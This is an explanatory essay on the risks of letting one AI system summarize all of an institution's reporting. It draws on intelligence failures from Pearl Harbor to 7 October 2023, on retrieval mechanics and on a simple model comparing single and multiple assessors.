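# The risks of running an institution's information through a single AI synthesizer

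## What a single synthesizer is and why institutions want one

A synthesizer is the person, office or AI system that turns many reports into the summary that decision-makers read. Most large institutions have several. An institution has a single synthesizer when its leaders get most of what they know about the outside world through just one. Some institutions have begun to give all or part of that role to an AI system.

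Intelligence services have run a human version of the single synthesizer for decades, and official inquiries have examined its failures in unusual detail. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as delegation. Leaders hand over the sensing, because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or look at an enemy's missiles themselves, and the sense-making, because they lack the capacity to work through what comes back. A leader will probably notice when a source's reports stop, but it is much harder to notice what an analyst left out when making sense of them.

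### From raw reporting to a decision

Officers call the usual path the intelligence cycle. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) lists its stages as collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Collectors deliver raw reporting, which is information from a source that no one has yet assessed or summarized, such as an agent's account of a dinner or a photograph of a railway yard. Processing makes the material readable, for instance by translation. Analysts then write a finished assessment, the judgment meant for decision-makers. In Washington, that may be an item in the President's Daily Brief, a short daily intelligence summary, or a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgment on a question, with any agency's dissent on record. The leader reads it, makes a decision, and usually asks for more information.

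Most of the difficulty lies in the analysis. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) describes the core of an analyst's work as forming hypotheses, choosing between rival interpretations, judging confidence and making dissent visible. Some of that work reaches the reader as caveats, where analysts note that a claim is uncertain, rests on limited evidence or comes from a doubtful source. A sentence about a missile test that accurately reflects the raw reporting can become misleading if its caveat is removed.

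All-source fusion means combining reports from every kind of source (agents, intercepts, images, public material) into one assessment. For example, suppose analysts put the chance that a neighbour will attack this month at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then receive an intercept that is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. This raises the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25 percent. An agent's report of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 9, a chance of 50 percent. If two desks had each seen only one of these reports, both would have put the chance at 25 percent.

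The calculation is correct only if the reports are independent. If the agent had merely heard about the intercepted call, the agent's report adds nothing and the right answer is still 25 percent. Only someone who holds both reports and knows where each came from has a chance of catching this.

### Why governments wanted one place

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of what happens when no single place brings an institution's information together. It traces which American officials held which warnings before 7 December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic traffic. In October they translated a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. The commanders in Hawaii never received it. In Washington, a few officials read the decrypts and handed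 them back to the courier, so hardly anyone could compare a message with those from the week before.

On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a Navy destroyer fired on a submarine near the harbour entrance, and soon afterwards an Army radar crew detected a large flight of aircraft approaching. The two reports went up separate chains of command, and nobody connected them before the bombing began.

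Congress created the CIA through the National Security Act of 1947, partly to "correlate and evaluate intelligence relating to the national security". Politico still describes the CIA as the analytic hub of the American intelligence agencies (article reposted by simplenewschannel, 2026). The armed services and the State Department kept their own analysts, so the CIA never had a monopoly on analysis.

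It did not have all the information either. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, found leads in separate offices, much as Wohlstetter had. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that one al-Qaeda operative had a US visa and another had a seat on a flight to Los Angeles. Both later took part in the hijackings, but the CIA did not put them on the government's watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent his headquarters a memo warning about extremists training at American flight schools. FBI agents in Minneapolis had not seen that memo when, in August, they arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda trainee who had alarmed his flight instructors.

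This is the strongest case for centralizing. More diligence at the separate desks cannot fix the problem, because an agent in Minneapolis cannot ask for a memo he does not know exists, so someone has to receive both documents.

Congress acted on that reasoning in December 2004, when it created the Director of National Intelligence to lead all the agencies and advise the president. Until then, the head of the CIA had done both. According to *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), senior intelligence leaders resisted the proposal, and the law made rivalry between the new director and the head of the CIA almost certain. Relations improved under later holders of the two posts, but *The Future of Intelligence* judges that integration is still incomplete.

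A central office might not have prevented either disaster. Wohlstetter's conclusion was less reassuring than the lesson reformers took from her. She held that the true signals of 1941 were mixed in with a mass of reports pointing to Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union, and that they stand out now because we know what happened. A central office would have received the misleading reports along with the true signals. Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst writing in the collection by Immerman and colleagues, doubts that better intelligence would have been enough to prevent the 2001 attacks. He puts more of the blame on policy and on the weak connection between analysts and the people they serve.

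Few people were allowed to read the decoded Japanese messages in 1941 because each additional reader made it more likely that Tokyo would learn that Americans had broken its codes. Richard Betts, in the same collection, lists balancing information sharing against source protection among the lasting problems of intelligence work.

So the record supports bringing reports together where someone can compare them, but it gives much less support to letting one office alone interpret them. Israel's reliance on a single assessor before the 1973 war and the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons are both evidence against doing that.

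The newer argument for a single synthesizer is the volume of information. *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that agencies can now collect far more than they can prioritize and interpret in time to act. Human staff cope by reading some reports closely, skimming others and never opening the rest. An AI system can at least process every page, which is a serious attraction for an institution with more reports than its staff can read.

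### How an AI synthesizer writes a brief

A hypothetical health ministry receives 1,200 reports a day from hospitals, laboratories, district offices and border posts. Reading them all once, at two minutes each, would take a person 40 hours, so the ministry has an AI system read them and write the minister a morning brief of 40 claims. If each claim is based on five reports and no report is used for more than one claim, the brief draws on 200 reports, and the other 1,000 leave no visible trace in it.

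One of the 1,200 comes from a nurse, also invented, at a border clinic. Four of her malaria patients have not improved on the standard drug. She suspects a bad batch but adds at the end that she cannot rule out resistance.

The nurse has already filtered her report by choosing what to write down. It then goes into a store, where software converts it to text, removes apparent duplicates, and cuts the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A smudged scan can come out as gibberish, and an attached photograph may not go in at all. If a cut falls just before the nurse's last sentence, her suspicion of a bad batch ends up in one passage and her doubt about it in another.

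Next comes retrieval, the step in which the system selects documents from the store before it writes an answer from them. In the most common design a small model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for the question. The system then scores each passage by the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

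Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the top k, where k is a number chosen by an engineer. Many systems also add a keyword search or use another model to rerank the top passages.

Everything below the cut-off is left out of that answer, however important it is. A similarity score measures resemblance to the question, and a report of something new may not resemble any question the ministry thought to ask. Suppose one standing question concerns drug-resistant infections and k is 50. If sixty laboratory passages use the word "resistant" in routine results about bacteria and the nurse's passage about a bad batch ranks 63rd, it is left out.

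The ministry may well be able to skip retrieval and give the model a full day's reports. 1,200 reports of 300 words each come to 360,000 words, or roughly 480,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), and some current models accept more than that at once. But last year's reports would not fit alongside them, and the model might need those to identify four failures at one clinic as unusual. Another design summarizes the reports in batches and then summarizes those summaries. This covers every report, but the second step cuts out more information.

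The language model then receives the retrieved passages, the request for 40 claims, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that readers of the output usually do not see. These instructions might include "lead with hospital capacity" or "leave out unconfirmed reports". The model writes one token at a time, picking each as a likely continuation of everything before it.

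The model can lose information in several ways within a single sentence. It can merge reports that differ, rank one matter above another, or turn "suspects" into "reports". It can also add something that no passage contained. Suppose the nurse's first passage did get through, through a different question about medicine supplies. The minister may then read that border clinics report problems with antimalarial stock. That is a fair summary of the passage, but the matter then goes to the purchasing department, and the people who track drug resistance don't hear about it.

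A human editor may check the draft before it goes out. Links from each claim to its source passages make that check much easier, but they lead only to passages the system selected. To find the nurse's last sentence, the editor would have to search the store for something the draft gives no reason to look for.

Finally, the readers ask the synthesizer questions. It retrieves passages and writes a new answer each time, so the wording of the question determines what comes back. "Is the stock problem serious?" and "Has any clinic seen treatment fail?" can bring up different passages. The second question would recover much of what was lost in the brief, but few ministers would think to ask it.

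### What changes when the office is a model

A human office also loses information at each of these points. Its staff work more slowly, get tired, and have favourite theories. An AI synthesizer differs in how its output reaches readers and in what remains afterwards.

One model can serve every reader at once, so a fault in the store or a careless line in the system prompt can reach the minister, the hospital directors and the border officials on the same morning. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure because when it stops or goes wrong, so does everything that depends on it.

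The same model can also tailor its answers to each reader. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief by practitioners who build such systems, argues that this is a main benefit. A manufacturer that ships through the Strait of Hormuz and a farming company that ships nothing through it need different things from the same analysis, but tailoring by hand costs too much to offer to more than a few clients. The President's Daily Brief shows how much work tailoring takes for one person. The practitioners' design keeps the shared analysis separate from each client's circumstances until the last possible moment, which should prevent one client's concerns from affecting the analysis everyone receives.

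Still, tailoring has a drawback inside a single institution. When a National Intelligence Estimate is wrong, every reader can argue about the same sentence. If the minister has asked a synthesizer whether hospitals are coping and the chief epidemiologist has asked which ones are not, they may walk into a meeting with two different pictures and no shared text to help them find the difference. Another article in The Cipher Brief welcomes the prospect of commanders and ambassadors questioning such a system in the half hour before a meeting, but the result it describes, intelligence as "the environment in which they decide", would be hard to audit.

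When someone in a human office cuts a paragraph from a report, that person can object, mention it to a colleague, or tell an inquiry about it years later. The 9/11 Commission learned much of what it did by interviewing people like that. A language model does not by itself retain a memory of earlier drafts, so unless the operator has kept records, nobody can say what was left out.

*After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests that human offices also keep poor records of how they reach their judgments. The hypotheses analysts considered and the biases they weighed are mostly left out of the finished document, and people's memory of them fades. The paper proposes storing each judgment as structured data when an analyst makes it, with its source attached, and never revising it, so that anyone can later score it against events. This is a good idea, and software makes it practical. A complete log of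 the passages the synthesizer retrieved on a given morning would be more reliable than any analyst's memory.

But the log explains only the choice of passages, not the writing. The same practitioners leave judgment to people for this reason. They observe that a model can produce a fluent account of its reasoning, but nobody can rely on that account as a true record of why it reached its conclusion. This is a better reason for caution than Pfaff's claim that models cannot think and will write as much if asked. What a model writes about its own abilities is weak evidence either way.

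### How far adoption has gone

The CIA's best-known tool of this kind is OSIRIS. According to The Cipher Brief, it uses language models to summarize large volumes of open-source material (public or commercially available information) and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot. Fortune (2024) had described an application that fits this description in May 2024, when CIA director William Burns was promising that AI would assist people, not replace them. OSIRIS handles the easiest part of the problem, because open-source material is plentiful and unclassified.

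Companies and civilian governments use similar assistants. Microsoft has sold 365 Copilot to large customers since late 2023, and it answers an employee's questions from the mail, chats and files the employee has permission to open. In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's responses to a consultation into themes for officials, which is a small version of the health ministry's problem. Neither Copilot nor Consult is a single synthesizer, because Copilot draws on different material for each employee and Consult handles one consultation at a time.

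On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described the agency's plans for AI at a Washington event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the agency, according to Ellis, had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said the agency would add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms within a few years. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, but it would help to draft key judgments, edit, and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also wanted the agency to use several suppliers so that no one company could constrain it.

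Help with drafting key judgments is a bigger step than it may sound, because they are the part of an assessment a busy reader is most likely to finish, and whoever writes the first draft chooses what goes in it.

Accounts of that first report differ, which matters to anyone citing it as a precedent. The Politico article on simplenewschannel says the CIA created its "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which credits Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) opens by saying the report was written without human involvement, but then says only that it "may be" the first of that kind. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from SCSP, which hosted the event, calls it "AI-assisted". GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a reprint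 of the Defense One story, says humans would still be "looped into the process", but this refers to the planned coworkers rather than the report.

None of these accounts quotes Ellis on the report. They may not conflict, since a person could have chosen the question and approved the result while a model wrote every sentence in between, and one reporter could call that autonomous and another assisted. The public record supports the claim that the CIA has used AI to generate at least one intelligence report, but it doesn't settle how much people contributed. SCSP has put video of the summit online for those who need the exact wording.

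What officials promise about human review may also differ from what already happens. At the same summit, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, wanted analysts to experiment freely while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers. But an article in The Cipher Brief says, in a passage about imagery analysis, that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The claim calls for some caution because the article is an opinion piece and names no product. The article also reports Ellis as saying that analysts are still working out how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output.

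A tool becomes a single synthesizer when it can access all of an institution's information, and the CIA is working toward that access. In June 2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, announced an effort to standardize data across the agency and integrate its holdings. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that only people can decide which path to follow, and that the agency would not wait for a risk-free approach. Neither Ratcliffe nor Ellis has described one AI system that reads all of the CIA's reporting and briefs its leaders.

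Writers in the CIA's journal, speaking for themselves and not the agency, go further. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst, warns that without change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it. Grunspan and colleagues propose a three-phase plan in which AI would first automate routine processing, then become a collaborator that combines data from many sources, and finally become a strategic partner that monitors world events and develops strategies. In the second phase, it would also "synthesize new data to fill gaps". An auditor should question that step, because a reader who cannot tell a filled gap from a reported fact can no longer distinguish raw reporting from assessment.

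Under the plan, small teams of people and AI systems would make their own decisions, free of the old hierarchy, but they would all draw on unified data. AI systems would also manage the flow of information between teams, sending insights to those who need them most, so some system would have to work out who needs what. A team that never received a report would be in the position of the agents in Minneapolis, who could not ask for something they did not know existed.

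## Deciding whether one body should assess everything

Once an institution has gathered its reports in one place, it has to decide who interprets them. It can give the job to one assessor, set up several that compete, or name a lead assessor and keep rivals. Israel had a single assessor until 1973 and a lead assessor with rivals after that. Its enemies surprised it disastrously under both arrangements, so its history is unusually useful for judging how much the choice matters.

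### One research department

In 1973 several Israeli agencies collected intelligence, but only one interpreted it for the government. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran spies and passed on their reports. The research department of Military Intelligence, part of the army's general staff, combined those reports with intercepts and photographs and judged what the evidence meant. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into that October's war, no other body in the country did such research. The chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet received no other estimate.

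That estimate mattered because reservists made up four-fifths of the army and needed time to reach the front. The Brookings Institution's *Enigma*, a history by the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel, reports that planners counted on at least two days' warning. Military Intelligence had gone further in 1972 and promised in writing that five or six days was much more likely. The commission found no grounds for an absolute promise of warning. It also found that the army had relied on the promise so fully that nobody had prepared a detailed plan for stopping a surprise attack on two fronts with regular troops alone.

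The department's analysts reasoned from what Israelis came to call "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and cripple its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The belief had a credible source. Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a spy for the Mossad, had reported that President Anwar Sadat was waiting for long-range bombers and Scud missiles from the Soviet Union.

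After April 1973 Marwan reported that Sadat had changed his plan. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles now seemed enough to protect an army that crossed the Suez Canal and advanced only about five miles. In August the Soviet Union also delivered Scud missiles. The department kept its conclusion even though the spy whose reports had supported the conception was now contradicting it, and Egypt had some of the weapons it was supposedly waiting for.

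A false alarm had strengthened Military Intelligence's confidence. In April, Marwan had warned that war would begin in mid-May. The agency told the cabinet that war was very unlikely, the army called up some reserves anyway, and no attack came.

### The warnings and what ministers heard

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan, which was officially still at war with Israel, flew in secretly to see the prime minister, Golda Meir. He told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in. Zusia Keniezer, the lieutenant colonel who ran Military Intelligence's Jordan desk, listened from another room and concluded that war with both countries was near. Aryeh Shalev, the head of research, called him an alarmist.

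Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at the army's Southern Command, reached a similar view from the movements of Egyptian units. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* records that on 1 and 3 October he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents on Egypt's war preparations. Siman-Tov argued that the large exercise Egypt had announced along the canal might be a cover. Gedalia accepted the headquarters view and did not pass the documents on, so the research department never had to answer them.

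Eli Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, controlled its estimate and also some of the best means of disproving it. These included secret listening devices in Egypt, which he was reluctant to use. In *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Ginsburg quotes Colonel Menachem Digli, who told the commission that he had asked Zeira to operate them two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. Zeira's staff first used them at midnight on Friday, fourteen hours before the attack.

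One warning did get through. The director of naval intelligence saw unusual patterns in Egyptian ship movements and issued a war warning to the fleet. *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* (Oren, 2022) recounts that the director needed only the navy chief's approval, which he got.

Ministers heard a much calmer assessment when Meir met a small group at her residence on 3 October. Zeira was ill, so Shalev spoke for Military Intelligence, and nobody had invited Zvi Zamir, the Mossad's director. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward, up from 250 during the May scare, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2. Shalev said that Syria feared an Israeli attack after a recent air battle and that Egypt was holding an exercise. He reminded Meir that his department had been right in May. According to the Brookings Institution account, she shook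 his hand at the end and thanked him for calming her down.

Two days later the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Military Intelligence wrote a 43-paragraph appraisal that still rated war a low probability. Meir called an urgent meeting at noon, but only for ministers who lived in Tel Aviv. The tourism minister, Moshe Kol, complained that he was an hour away and learned of a possible war only at noon the next day, according to cabinet records described in the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

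By then Marwan had met Zamir in London and told him to expect an attack at 6 p.m. on 6 October, the fast day of Yom Kippur. Zamir phoned the warning to Israel before dawn. Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m. On the Golan Heights 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, and along the canal about 450 soldiers in small forts faced five Egyptian divisions. Israel recovered and won, but 2,656 Israelis died.

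### What the inquiry found, and who disagrees

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure: stubborn adherence to the conception, the baseless promise of timely warning, and a readiness to explain each new report as an exercise or a defensive move. It recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar, among others. It found no fault with the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had followed his advisers.

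It also blamed the structure and proposed remedies, which Shlaim (1976) sets out in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*. The prime minister would get an intelligence adviser with a small staff and access to every agency's material. The Mossad would get a unit to evaluate what it collected, and the Foreign Ministry a stronger, independent research department. Fixed rules would govern which raw reports went to each research unit and to the prime minister and defence minister. Military Intelligence would concentrate on military questions, pass its analysts' conflicting views on to readers, and continually review its estimates.

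Shlaim agrees that the monopoly produced narrow and dogmatic thinking, because no rival ever forced the department to defend its premises. But he thinks the commission relied on hindsight, dwelling on the reports that turned out to matter and giving too little weight to contrary signs, some of which Egypt and Syria had planted.

A more radical objection is that the commission blamed the wrong people. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, argues that the commission was biased in favour of Meir and Dayan, and that one of its members, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin, used it to revive reforms he had proposed in 1963. In Oren's account the two leaders knew enough to act, but thought that doing so would do more harm than waiting, with an election three weeks away, and expected the army to repel any invasion easily. If they had taken the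 worst case seriously, they would not have needed a second agency to raise the estimate from "low" to "medium".

Oren is right that a low probability does not by itself determine what to do. A government can sensibly mobilize against a 5 percent chance of invasion if invasion would be ruinous. Dayan, for example, doubted Hussein's warning but still sent part of an armoured brigade to the Golan. According to the Brookings Institution history, such reinforcements saved the position there.

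Still, Dayan told the commission that he had never heard an estimate that disputed Zeira's. This claim was convenient for him, but it fits the 3 October meeting, where nobody argued that war was likely. The monopoly helps explain why the leaders heard no rival estimate, but not why King Hussein's warning, which he delivered to the prime minister in person, changed so little.

The American record also suggests that the monopoly was not the whole cause. Washington had several analytic offices, yet the CIA still concluded that the Arab states would not attack. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an internal postmortem blamed preconceptions about Arab weakness, too much information, and groupthink, meaning a group's failure to test a belief its members share. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, recalled a general assumption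 that the Israelis knew best, so the American assessment partly repeated the Israeli one.

An intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, did expect war that September, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. But as Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* explains, the rules barred her agency from issuing finished assessments. She briefed the CIA on 4 October and met with scepticism.

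### Fifty years of rivals

Israel carried out part of the reform. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry built up research staffs, but Military Intelligence remained by far the largest assessor. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) attributes this mainly to inertia, resistance from Military Intelligence and politicians' lack of interest. Roll also cites Zamir's explanation that senior ministers in 1974 did not want the new prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, to gain so much power over intelligence. Three more official panels returned to the problem between 2003 and 2007. JPPI's *Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight* says the new branches "did not change much" in practice.

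Military Intelligence also created a review department to challenge its own analysts. Israelis know it as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers look for weak assumptions in the leading assessment and argue for another reading. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a history by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, describes the department's ups and downs over five decades. The historians found that it worked best when the head of Military Intelligence trusted the department's head. Attempts to set up similar units in the Mossad and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had little success.

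They also saw a newer problem that any ministry with an AI synthesizer would share. As the volume of material grew, a small review staff could check less and less of it. The reviewers also fell behind in technical skill, while their colleagues came to trust automated analysis more.

A rival can have the authority to disagree and still not use it. When Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, the Mossad managed relations with the Phalangists, a Christian militia, and had become the main interpreter of Lebanese politics. Yehoshua Saguy, the director of Military Intelligence, did not want to clash with the Mossad and the defence minister over how violent the militia might be. After Phalangists massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, an official inquiry found that he had avoided his duty to assess that danger.

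In the late 1990s Military Intelligence changed direction and integrated its parts more closely. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how it put one officer in charge of both analysis and collection policy for each major problem, so that fewer reports would be lost between the two. It also began to offer ministers policy recommendations. Combining the two roles probably does reduce the number of lost reports, but it gives one person something like Zeira's position, with power over both the estimate and the search for evidence against it.

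### The failure of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli Military Intelligence had obtained a copy of Hamas's attack plan, known as Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier.

Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe what happened to the warnings. Senior officers believed that Hamas wanted quiet and the income that came with it, and that the group could not mount a large ground attack. They dismissed Jericho Wall as an aspiration. When a noncommissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit reported drills that matched the plan, a superior called the scenario imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported men with maps studying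 the fence, and a commander threatened one of them with a court-martial if she kept talking about it.

This time an official dissenter also spoke up. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays an Israeli television report that the head of the review department challenged the assessment four times between 21 and 27 September. He sent two papers to senior military and political decision-makers and made the case in person at two meetings, one with the head of Military Intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

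Army investigators counted at least five warning signs the night before the 2023 Hamas invasion, including dozens of Israeli SIM cards that were activated in Gaza. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each, mostly that they had seen similar things before. The chief of staff consulted two other generals, but Ynet's *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* reports that neither the head of Military Intelligence, the lead assessor, nor his head of research took part. In 1973 it was the rival who had been missing from the key meeting.

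The rivals did not help, partly because nearly all of them believed the same thing. Roll writes that the assumption about Hamas came in large part from Israel's political leaders, who had built their Palestinian policy on it. He notes that Military Intelligence and Shin Bet shared responsibility for the Gaza assessment in 2023, and that no senior figure spent months arguing for another view, as someone had in 1973. He considers the 2023 failure deeper than the 1973 one in some respects.

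The rivals were also short of evidence and staff. Shin Bet's inquiry found gaps in the agency's own intelligence collection in Gaza. Hanauer and Connell say the review department had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. They suggest that structured methods for testing assumptions would have helped, but doubt that the department would have persuaded the commanders however many staff it had.

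Shared responsibility may even have weakened monitoring for signs of war. Lawfare reports that Shin Bet's inquiry recommended that the agency leave warnings of war to the military and concentrate on terrorism. That would make it clear who must give the warning, but it would also mean relying again on a single assessor for the kind of question it got wrong in 1973.

The review department could write to anyone, but nobody who received its warnings had to move a battalion, aim a sensor at Gaza or even reply. To change anything, its head had to persuade the officers whose judgment he was disputing.

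### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, uses a simple model to compare two ways of combining fallible judges. In a polyarchy, any one judge can approve a project, while in a hierarchy, every level must approve it. Sah and Stiglitz had investments in mind, but the arithmetic also applies to alarms.

Let p be the chance that one assessor raises the alarm. For two independent assessors of equal skill, the chance of an alarm is:

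either may raise it: 1 − (1 − p)²

both must agree: p²

Suppose each assessor catches 70 percent of real threats and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet cases. If either can raise the alarm alone, the pair misses a threat only when both miss it, which happens 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real threats.

| Rule | Threats caught | False alarms in quiet cases | Caught out of 10 | False alarms out of 990 |
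|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 70% | 10% | 7 | 99 |
| Either may raise the alarm | 91% | 19% | 9.1 | 188 |
| Both must agree | 49% | 1% | 4.9 | 10 |

Compared with one assessor, the "either" rule catches 2.1 more threats and adds 89 false alarms, while the "both" rule misses 2.1 more threats and avoids 89 false alarms. With these numbers, "either" is the better rule if a missed threat does more harm than about 42 false alarms, and "both" is better if it does less.

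Because the gains and losses are exactly symmetrical, a single assessor is never the best of the three options unless a second one costs too much to run. Cost was a serious objection when a second assessor meant another department of analysts. A second AI system is much cheaper, but the institution must still pay people to investigate 89 more false alarms.

A single assessor could also catch more threats by raising alarms on weaker evidence. But under the standard bell-curve model of detection, an assessor with the skill assumed here would have to raise false alarms in about 32 percent of quiet cases to catch 91 percent of threats. Two independent assessors catch the same share with false alarms in 19 percent of quiet cases, because the second adds new information.

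These figures hold only if the two assessors make their mistakes independently. If both make the same mistakes on the same cases, the second adds nothing and the figures go back to 70 and 10 percent.

The model also applies inside the monopoly of 1973, because Military Intelligence, though a single assessor from the outside, was a hierarchy. Siman-Tov had to recognize the threat, and then Gedalia, Shalev and Zeira each had to agree. If four officers each independently recognize 70 percent of real threats, all four will recognize the same threat only 24 percent of the time. An organization of competent people can therefore miss threats that most of them would have caught alone, though the figure is only an illustration because real officers influence one another.

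In 1973, Israeli naval intelligence could raise an alarm that its own fleet would act on without first convincing Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. By 2023 Israel had what looked like a polyarchy, because several bodies were free to give their views, but a warning still needed agreement from the top before anyone acted on it. For an auditor, what action each assessor can trigger alone matters more than how many assessors there are.

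### What centralization gains and what each reform costs

In *Intelligence Failures* (2005), the economist Luis Garicano and the judge Richard Posner examined the case for centralizing American intelligence in light of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Agencies missed the real threat of the attacks, partly because they had not combined their information. On Iraq, they agreed on a threat that did not exist. A remedy for one of these errors can make the other more likely, and Garicano and Posner doubted that more central control would improve intelligence overall.

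A central office can bring related reports together, decide who covers what, and avoid paying two offices to do the same work. But if analysts also see each other's conclusions, it can be rational for them to stop using their own evidence.

Suppose attack and quiet are equally likely, and each analyst's private evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time. Two analysts have already said "quiet", each based on their own evidence. A third has evidence of an attack. It cancels out one of the earlier judgments and leaves the other, so the chance of an attack is 30 percent. The third analyst sensibly says "quiet" too, and a fourth with the same kind of evidence would do the same. A leader then sees four analysts agree, even though the evidence is evenly split. Ambitious analysts also have a career reason to conform, since they are unlikely to lose their careers over a mistake everyone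 else made too.

This supports collecting the raw reports in one place but having analysts form their first judgments separately. They can compare conclusions once each has written one down. An AI synthesizer makes that order harder to keep because its draft is usually ready before anyone else has started.

Richard Betts was more pessimistic about reorganization. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) he argued that most of the famous intelligence failures happened because leaders misread or disregarded the warnings they had, and that each structural reform creates problems of its own. If analysts always assume the worst, leaders tire of false alarms. Competing assessments let a leader choose the most convenient one, or leave him with no clear guidance. If a permanent devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, the objections can become a ritual that colleagues learn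 to ignore.

Israel provides an example of each. The alarm of May 1973 made the one in October easier to dismiss. According to Oren, Zeira's successor after the war, Shlomo Gazit, was so anxious not to seem optimistic that he gave Dayan a list of 18 things Syria might do. In September 2023 the review department did its job four times without effect.

An institution that expects to fail can still choose which failures it would rather have, even though Betts's argument can sound like a reason to leave things alone. The ratio of 42 to 1 is a way to make that choice explicit, and the choice will differ from one decision to the next.

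### When the ministry could rely on one synthesizer

A single synthesizer is defensible where errors are noticed quickly and are easy to undo. In the hypothetical health ministry, one is probably enough for hospital capacity. If the morning brief wrongly lists spare beds in a district, the hospital directors will complain within hours and the ministry can correct the mistake.

Drug resistance is different, because it can spread for months before it appears in the national figures. Suppose that 1 percent of reports like the nurse's, of four malaria patients who did not improve, reflect real resistance. Testing the four patients might cost 2,000 dollars, and missing resistance might cost 5 million, a ratio of 2,500 to 1. That is far above 42, so the synthesizer and the ministry's own drug-resistance team should each be able to order the tests without the other's agreement.

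The costs are different for replacing the standard drug nationwide. If an unnecessary change costs 20 million dollars and failing to make a necessary one costs 50 million, the ratio is 2.5 to 1, and on the same evidence both should have to agree before the drug is replaced. Once the test results arrive, the chance of resistance will no longer be 1 percent, and someone will have to redo the calculation.

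The team cannot use that power if it sees only the brief, so it also needs some of the raw reports. If border clinics send 60 a day, for example, one person can read them in two hours and should write down their own view before opening the synthesizer's draft.

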